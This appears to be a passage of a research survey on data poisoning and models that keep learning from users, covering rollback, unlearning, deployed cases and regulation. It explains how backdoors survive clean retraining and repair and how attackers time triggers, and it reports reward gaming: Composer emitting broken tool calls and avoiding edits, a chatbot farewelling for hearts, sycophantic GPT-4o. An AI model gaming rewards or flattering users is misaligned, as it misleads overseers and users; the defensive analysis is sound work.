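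A staged release works well for faults that appear often, but it can miss rare ones. If poisoning affects one request in 100,000, a first stage of 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of including an affected request. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the operator would need about 300,000 requests, and would still have to recognise that the answer was wrong. An attacker with a backdoor trigger can also avoid detection during the rollout by waiting to use it until everyone has the new version.

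### Going back

To undo an update, the operator needs the earlier checkpoints and a record of which data went into each one, to identify the last checkpoint trained before any poisoned data was used. Each checkpoint should include the state of the training procedure and the settings of any filters, since poisoned data can change these too.

The longer the poison goes unnoticed, the more learning a rollback discards. If a coding model gets a new checkpoint every five hours and the operator discovers an attack after two weeks, a rollback discards about 67 updates. The operator can recover much of the lost learning by removing the bad items and training again on the rest, if the data still exists. But honest data collected while the poisoned model was in use may also be tainted, because people can click only on what a recommender shows them and rate only what a chatbot writes.

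The most recent checkpoint that looks healthy isn't necessarily clean, as the accumulative attack of Pang and colleagues showed.

Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews attacks on federated learning in which several participants plant a backdoor together. After 120 rounds of clean training, one such backdoor still worked on 99.5% of handwritten digits, 79.5% of small photographs and 57.8% of traffic signs. Twelve of the 19 studies reviewed don't report a clean period, so it is hard to say how typical this result is.

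Lian and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned image models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger so that the operator can train the model to ignore it. The repair worked less well when the attackers had split the trigger into pieces and trained the model on each piece separately. When the pieces were in the corners of the image, the backdoor kept 23 points more of its success rate after the repair than one trained on the whole trigger. Models trained on pieces also tended to respond to a single piece almost as strongly as to the full pattern, so an operator who tested only the full pattern would misjudge what remained of the backdoor.

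Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen examples without a complete rollback. Exact unlearning retrains whatever was trained on those examples, this time leaving them out. To reduce the retraining, an operator can split the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. Removing an example then means retraining only one of the 20 models, though each model has learned from much less data. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to reduce the effect of the bad examples. They need less computation, but they don't guarantee that the result matches a model trained without those examples.

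Both forms remove only what the operator has identified. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents where 250 would be enough, and the operator finds 200 of them. Even perfect unlearning leaves the other 300, so the backdoor probably survives.

### A sound order of steps

Some checks depend on earlier ones, so the operator has to record where data came from before mixing it, and finish choosing a candidate before opening the final test data.

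| Step | Attack that can still succeed |
|---|---|
| 1. Record each item's sender, time and destination checkpoint | One person who uses many accounts |
| 2. Hold new data back and pass it through the gates | Plausible lies, and correctly labelled items such as the dictionary emails |
| 3. Cap each contributor's influence | Many contributors who each push slightly in the same direction |
| 4. Train from the last approved checkpoint with small steps, anchoring and trusted examples | A trigger that none of the trusted prompts contains, or poison already in the checkpoint |
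| 5. Freeze one candidate and test it by slice on fresh trusted data | An error aimed at a group too small or too obscure to have a slice |
| 6. Run it beside the old model on live traffic | False claims inside the area the update was meant to change |
| 7. Release it in stages | A backdoor whose owner waits for full release |
| 8. Keep old checkpoints and their data, and practise restoring them | Poison that nobody notices, or that is older than the oldest saved checkpoint |

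The regression test failed to filter out lies, but it belongs in step 5 as a check for general damage. Hu and Duan's task-to-task check fits between steps 4 and 5, where it can catch a sudden shift but not a gradual one.

A recommender that updates every few minutes can't go through all eight steps each time. One compromise is to put the fast updates in an adapter, discard it every night, and send the day's data through the full sequence to produce the next permanent checkpoint. An attacker could still do harm for a day, but would have to get past the slower checks to make the harm last.

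## Records of deployed systems that learned from their users

Controlled tests can't show how often a model goes wrong in a product people use every day. Most of that evidence comes from the companies that run the products. In some of their accounts, people sent a system bad data on purpose. In others, users acted in good faith but the model still learned the wrong thing, because a click or a rating is only a rough sign of what someone wants.

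### Suggestions in a code editor

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool of the same name, announced that SpaceX has bought it. SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build by early December 2026, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). Before the renaming, Cursor's engineers published two accounts of how they train models on users' behaviour.

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model can show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

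Their simplified example has a model that should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better by suggesting nothing. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of the suggestion's length.

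The training method adjusts the model using users' reactions to the current version's suggestions. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect new reactions before it can update the model again. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive, far too many for anyone to read.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions for the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they didn't want.

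Dishonest users could lower the threshold for showing a suggestion by accepting everything. If a share v of users do this, a suggestion that honest users accept with probability p has an average reward of v + (1 − v)p − 0.25, so the model shows it if p is above (0.25 − v)/(1 − v). With v at 5%, the threshold falls from 25% to 21%, which would be a minor annoyance. But in code that few people write, such as calls to an obscure library, a handful of accounts could supply most of the reactions. Jackson and colleagues don't mention any such attack.

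### A coding agent with a new checkpoint every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands to complete whole tasks. Most of its training takes place in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes virtual machines that copy real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. In these simulated sessions, the model attempts a task several times and learns from the better attempts.

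In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor also trains its model on real sessions. The company collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on the prompts, code and editor actions of anyone who has turned off Privacy Mode. Anyone with an ordinary account may therefore be able to contribute training data to a model that other people use. The training rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch, which probably reduces the effect of a few hostile accounts.

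Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving some users the updated model and comparing them with the rest. With the update, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so these gains show that the method improved what it targeted but are weaker evidence that the code got better.

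The release check includes CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and outside users can't alter these tasks. They are also more realistic than those in many public benchmarks. A typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code and has a 390-character description, while the public tests that Cursor examined require changes to 7 to 10 lines and give much longer instructions.

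Like other regression tests, CursorBench should catch general damage but could miss a planted flaw that affects only one library. Cursor looks for "significant" regressions but doesn't give the threshold.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means getting a higher reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's live training, neither of which involved a hostile user.

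Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and it sometimes writes a tool call that doesn't work. Cursor had been discarding those examples from the training data, so they could never bring a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to produce broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. Operators usually discard faulty data to protect a model, but here the model could influence which data was faulty.

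The other fault was harder to recognise because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

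An ordinary test could easily have missed that the model had become reluctant to edit code. One evaluation in *Composer 2 Technical Report* checks that the model leaves the code alone when a user has only asked a question, and a reluctant model would probably do well on it.

Later in 2026, Cursor described a less direct use of feedback. According to a talk summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), staff working on Composer use complaints and usage figures to help them choose evaluations and write harder training tasks. A hostile user would therefore have to influence what the staff decide to work on, which is slower than influencing a reward that is used directly to update the weights.

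### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a response a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which responses would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

They compared three versions with real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in the weight given to the predicted hearts.

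| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row shows what went wrong. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight, it sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

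The users' heart reactions were sincere, so removing dishonest users would not have fixed the problem. A farewell was only a sign that a conversation had gone well, and producing more farewells didn't make conversations better.

Han and colleagues found the farewells by reading responses. The problem did not show up in the number of hearts, which was highest for the version with the worst problem. They had earlier found that average predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real heart rates of ten previous chatbot versions. They proposed using the prediction as a release check together with tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, but the prediction alone would have favoured the version that kept saying goodbye.

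The prediction model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering the training data for safety only slightly improved its scoring of refusals, so Meta left the data largely unfiltered, including hostile examples, and relied on the separate safety reward.

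Sparse feedback could also help an attacker. Ordinary users give a heart to about one response in 1,000, so someone who gave one to every response would supply about 1,000 times as many positive examples per message as an ordinary user. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial but don't measure how often.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

A similar problem reached the public through ChatGPT in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

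OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

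Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.7, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. When the two rewards are added, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

In the second row, training favours flattery even though the primary reward still has the larger weight. OpenAI doesn't publish the reward weights it actually used. It also calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from retraining the model without the ratings, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

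OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so any bias towards agreeable answers in the training data could also have improved the test result.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

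OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This reduced the harm quickly because it required no change to the weights. The next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the faulty model had been the default for about three days. The service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

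The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last change should help reduce answers that please people at first and disappoint them later. But long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure than a click, so a system that relied on it would have to update more slowly.

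OpenAI updated ChatGPT periodically rather than continuously, releasing five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each after a round of testing. This slow schedule didn't prevent the failure, but it meant that OpenAI knew which update to undo and had a recent version to return to.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from collecting data to calculating rewards may contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users who are trying to get work done will complain or reject the result, so each attempt to cheat helps reveal a flaw in the system.

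Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training in the real product at least removes that difference. OpenAI's own tests missed ChatGPT's sycophancy, which became obvious within days of full release.

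However, users' feedback can reflect only what they notice. A programmer will notice code that doesn't run, but may not notice code that skips a security check, like the code planted in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment. Feedback on an edit Composer suggests usually arrives within an hour, while a security flaw can stay hidden for months. Until someone finds the flaw, the edit remains in the codebase and counts as a success by one of Cursor's main measures.

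Training can reward a flawed shortcut even if some users notice the flaw. Suppose a shortcut persuades users to accept five more edits in every hundred, and they spot the resulting flaw in one edit in every hundred. If accepted and rejected edits count equally, training still favours the shortcut.

Cursor's argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and in all these cases it didn't. At Meta, users responded to the fault with more hearts. Cursor's staff found the missing edits through monitoring, not because the reward fell. People can also monitor simulated training, so it is less likely to miss problems than Cursor's argument suggests. During Composer 2's simulated training, staff saw the model begin to put long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times use only the terminal instead of its other tools. They added new rewards in response to such behaviour.

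The argument also depends on users wanting the model to work well. An attacker who wants the model to write insecure code will give that code positive feedback, which the system treats as approval.

### The attack on Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of deliberate abuse by users, though it is uncertain how much Tay learned from the abuse. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a teenage girl. Within 16 hours, Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, some racist, sexist or antisemitic, and Microsoft took it offline.

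In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld noted at the time that Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked.

In one well-documented part of the method, anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and have it post whatever came next (Walker 2016, in the magazine *Reason*). *Repeat After Me*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that this explains the episode and that people misused a feature instead of teaching the model anything. It cites a search of Tay's tweets by the news site The Verge, which found that many of the worst were copies of what users had written.

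Copying doesn't explain everything Tay said. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, and nobody had told it to repeat that sentence. Walker also quotes one of Tay's developers as saying on launch day, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets".

At least three explanations fit such replies:

- Tay changed its parameters in response to conversations, which would make this a case of field training.
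- It stored users' phrases and reused them later without changing its parameters. PCWorld reports that many people believed something like this had happened with repeated phrases.
- The material was already in the data that Microsoft used before launch, and a user's question happened to bring it out.

Microsoft could have settled whether users changed Tay's model by publishing the system's design, or by showing whether a phrase from one user later appeared in replies to people who had never used that phrase. Tay shows that strangers can quickly get a public chatbot to produce abusive messages, but without that information it isn't reliable evidence that they changed the model.

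### Attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter

Gmail provides a clearer example of attempted poisoning. Bursztein (2018), a Google researcher who worked on defences against abuse, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

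The attackers gave Gmail false labels, which the dictionary attack on SpamBayes did not use. Checking labels could therefore have helped Gmail, although there were too many for a person to check.

Bursztein recommends running a new classifier beside the old one, testing it on a fixed set of curated messages, and limiting each contributor's influence. He suggests either capping the number of examples from each user or giving a user's reports less weight as they send more.

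Suppose a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. A thousand reports from one account then have a combined weight of about 7.5, while single reports from a thousand accounts have a combined weight of 1,000. Spammers therefore have a reason to spread their reports across many accounts. Bursztein describes active black markets in accounts and internet addresses, and attributes much of their growth to limits of this kind across the industry.

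He also describes people who abuse feedback to get a competitor's legitimate content penalised, and cites a black-market post about using Google to do this. The contractor in the SpamBayes example had a similar aim. In another of his cases, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. This shows how readily people manipulate ratings, but he doesn't claim that it changed a trained model.

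Bursztein's account is good evidence that spammers do try to poison a live classifier. Writing about SpamBayes in 2008, Mason had not seen them try this with the dictionary attack. The account is much weaker evidence of how well they succeed, because Bursztein gives no figures for the number of false reports or for the filter's accuracy before and after, and he doesn't state whether any of the four attempts worked. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker who shifted one part might still not have got any spam through.

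### Attacks that leave no record

These companies chose what to publish about their own systems. Cursor had a product to promote, so it had reason to describe faults it had already fixed. Microsoft and OpenAI were explaining failures the public had seen. An operator that discovers a successful attack before anyone else has little reason to announce it, and publishing the details could help others copy it.

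The faults in these accounts were also conspicuous. Tay posted abuse in public, ChatGPT flattered people all over the world, and the Gmail attackers sent so many reports that they stood out on a chart. A few hundred votes for a false claim about a small company would not stand out in this way. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that successful poisoning is rare, though it isn't evidence that it is common.

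Collections of incidents don't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database, which includes Microsoft's apology for Tay, consists of submitted reports, so it can contain only incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. To estimate how often field training goes wrong, researchers would also need to know how many updates operators release and how thoroughly they examine each one. Composer alone could receive about 1,750 updates a year at one checkpoint every five hours. Cursor has described two faults in its live training but hasn't said how many checkpoints it searched for others.

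## What regulators and standards bodies require of systems that keep learning

Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours because nobody outside the company has to approve it. Makers of medical devices and aircraft usually need approval before they can sell a product, and a model that keeps learning soon differs from the one the regulator examined. Requiring new approval for every update would make frequent field training impossible, so regulators have looked for alternatives.

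### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease. Manufacturers normally have to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law allows the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

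The agency explained what such a plan should contain in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, which the FDA issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether software will make it automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes a pass mark for each test, fixed in advance.
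- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The guidance itself isn't binding, but an authorised plan is. If a manufacturer departs from it, selling the device is generally illegal.

A plan can let the manufacturer retrain the model on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve the model for a particular group of patients. The intended use has to stay the same, so a pneumonia detector couldn't become a cancer detector. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a plan to learn from whatever data hospitals send would be too vague.

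The agency expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version it replaces. Suppose the plan allows sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model detects, to fall by at most 2 percentage points, and every update lowers it by 1 point. Each update passes the comparison with the version before it, but the third fails the comparison with the original because sensitivity has fallen by 3 points in total.

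A similar rule applies to later products. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, changes that the FDA never examined individually could become the standard for other products.

The FDA calls automatic updates "continuous learning" and is willing to consider them, though it says they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change. For example, a manufacturer might let the software move an alarm threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 but keep the network's weights fixed. Poisoned data could then move the threshold to one end of that range at most. Limiting changes to the weights would not guarantee a similar bound on the effect of poisoned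 data.

It isn't clear how much manufacturers use this freedom. When the 2024 guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning they didn't learn in use. The guidance gives no figures for how many plans the FDA has authorised or how many of them allow automatic updates.

The recommendations on data mainly concern whether it represents the patients and whether the diagnoses attached to it are reliable. Following them would catch some poisoning by accident, since the manufacturer has to keep test data separate and cannot release an update that fails testing. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the August 2025 version, also mention plans for monitoring and rollback. But a backdoor that affects very few patients could pass all these checks.

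### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets high-risk systems continue learning after sale if their developers address certain risks. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education and biometrics, and AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a model decides which patients to refer for a disease test. Two groups of 1,000 patients each contain 100 people with the disease, but the model refers 80 of these people in one group and only 40 in the other. If the hospital records everyone else as healthy, the disease appears twice as common in the first group. A model trained on these records would probably refer even fewer people from the second group.

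The same article requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act doesn't specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand. It also doesn't require developers to guarantee protection, which is sensible given the proved limits on what any defence can do.

The EU AI Act also allows a form of advance approval. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the developer determined them before the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

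This resembles the FDA's plan, but an outside body doesn't always examine it. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, the developer does the assessment itself. A developer could therefore define the permitted changes broadly and judge for itself whether the definition is acceptable, although the authorities could challenge it later.

None of the duties in Article 15 applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by 29 July 2026, when Orrick published its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

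According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. The rule on changes determined in advance is in section 5, outside the delay, but it presumably has little practical effect until the requirements checked in an assessment start to apply.

### Fixed models in aviation

European aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, now in its second issue. The paper is written for models that finish learning before approval and offers no route to approval for a model that keeps learning in flight.

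The main reason is what EASA calls learning assurance. A manufacturer has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the trained model works well on data it hasn't seen. This evidence applies only to one set of weights, so it doesn't cover the changed model if the system learns from a flight.

The second issue deals mostly with supervised learning, which uses labelled data, and adds some objectives for unsupervised learning, which doesn't. It leaves reinforcement learning to a later update. This excludes some offline training as well as field training, since a manufacturer could use reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze the model before its first flight.

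EASA also limits the use of frozen models. Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could cause, with level A for the most critical functions. EASA will not at first accept supervised learning at levels A or B, and it will accept unsupervised learning only at level D, where a failure would have minor effects.

A manufacturer could still record data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. The model would adapt more slowly, but that may be acceptable for a system that recognises runways, which change little from month to month.

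EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into formal rules. EASA says its first proposal responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The AI Act's provisions on systems that learn after sale could eventually lead EASA to write rules for them, but the Act doesn't oblige EASA to approve such systems.

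### A proof in favour of constant updates

In June 2026 NIST argued against "one and done" security, in which a developer sets up protections once and then leaves them alone. It called for continuous monitoring and updating, and supported this with a mathematical proof by one of its scientists. The proof is about filters on what people ask an AI system, and the operator would make the updates NIST has in mind, so the argument does not clearly count against freezing a model at approval.

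Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent set of mathematical rules capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He considers a checker that verifies statements about forbidden prompts, such as requests for help with making a bomb. The statement in his proof is:

"Every program that outputs the prompt x is more than n bits long."

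There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

Suppose that for every n, the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program would need about log₂ n bits to store n, plus instructions of fixed length. If n is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long, but it would output a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so once n is large enough, the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt.

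Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The proof doesn't establish this, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that refused every request would be useless, but it would block every forbidden prompt, and the theorem applies to it too.

The version for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length, has a further problem. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false, so a checker that doesn't verify it is working correctly.

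Test results support the practical conclusion better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites recent tests in which attacks through prompts almost always succeeded against AI agents. He recommends that operators search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails to block them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

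An operator can do all this with a frozen model, by writing new filter rules and testing them before release. If the operator instead trains the filter automatically on prompts that users report as attacks, the filter becomes a field-trained model. People could then report harmless requests in bulk until the filter blocks such requests, much as the dictionary emails made SpamBayes block legitimate mail.

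NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary guidance. To counter poisoning, it recommends cleaning data before training, using training methods that limit the effect of bad examples, and recording where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. A publisher of web data can provide a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. A developer can use the hash to check that the file is the one the publisher intended, but not that its contents are true. Hashes help even less with a stream of data from users, because a user's original submission may already be false.

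### Adapting a diagnostic model to one hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The hospital's patients are older than those in the training data and its scanner is a different make, so the model misses too many cases. The hospital wants the model to learn from local X-rays and the diagnoses that doctors later record.

| Approach | Can the model adapt to this hospital? | Who examines the change? |
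|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | Yes, if the authorised plan includes local adaptation | The FDA reviews the method in advance, and the manufacturer tests each update |
| EU AI Act | Yes, without a new assessment if the developer determined the change in advance | The first assessment covers the permitted changes, and the developer remains responsible for each update |
| EASA's approach, if a medical regulator adopted it | Only through a new fixed version, trained and tested before use | The regulator, before approving the new version |
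| NIST's proposal for continuous updating | It doesn't settle this, because it concerns guardrails | The operator |

The FDA expects a plan for local adaptation to explain which conditions justify a different version. It also expects the labelling to describe the version each site is using. The plan covers changes that follow the manufacturer's protocol, so it wouldn't cover a hospital that retrained the model outside that protocol. Once the EU's postponed rules apply, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system will take on the developer's legal duties.

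Testing a local version is difficult under any of these rules. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. Such data help show whether a model works widely, but X-rays from other hospitals can't show whether this version suits this hospital's patients. The manufacturer would also need local test cases, which it could not use for training.

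The hospital may not have enough local pneumonia cases to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. If the model detects 90 of 100 cases, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about plus or minus 6 percentage points. Halving that margin would require nearly 400 cases. At 100 cases a year, collecting them would take almost four years, and the hospital might have bought another scanner by then. Testing the old and new versions on the same X-rays would require fewer cases if the two mostly agree, but a formal certificate for the upgrade could require far more.

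The hospital knows who supplies its data, so a flood of false reports from strangers is less likely than on a public website. The records can still mislead the model. Doctors who see its answer before making a diagnosis may tend to agree with it, and patients it labels healthy may never have another test, so the model would be trained on its own mistakes as if they were correct.

The EU's requirement to address feedback loops applies directly to this problem. The FDA's guidance is also relevant, since the agency asks whether the manufacturer is using the best available method to establish the correct diagnosis. One solution is to have doctors who haven't seen the model's answers examine a random sample of patients. The sample has to include patients the model classified as healthy, because any missed cases are among them.
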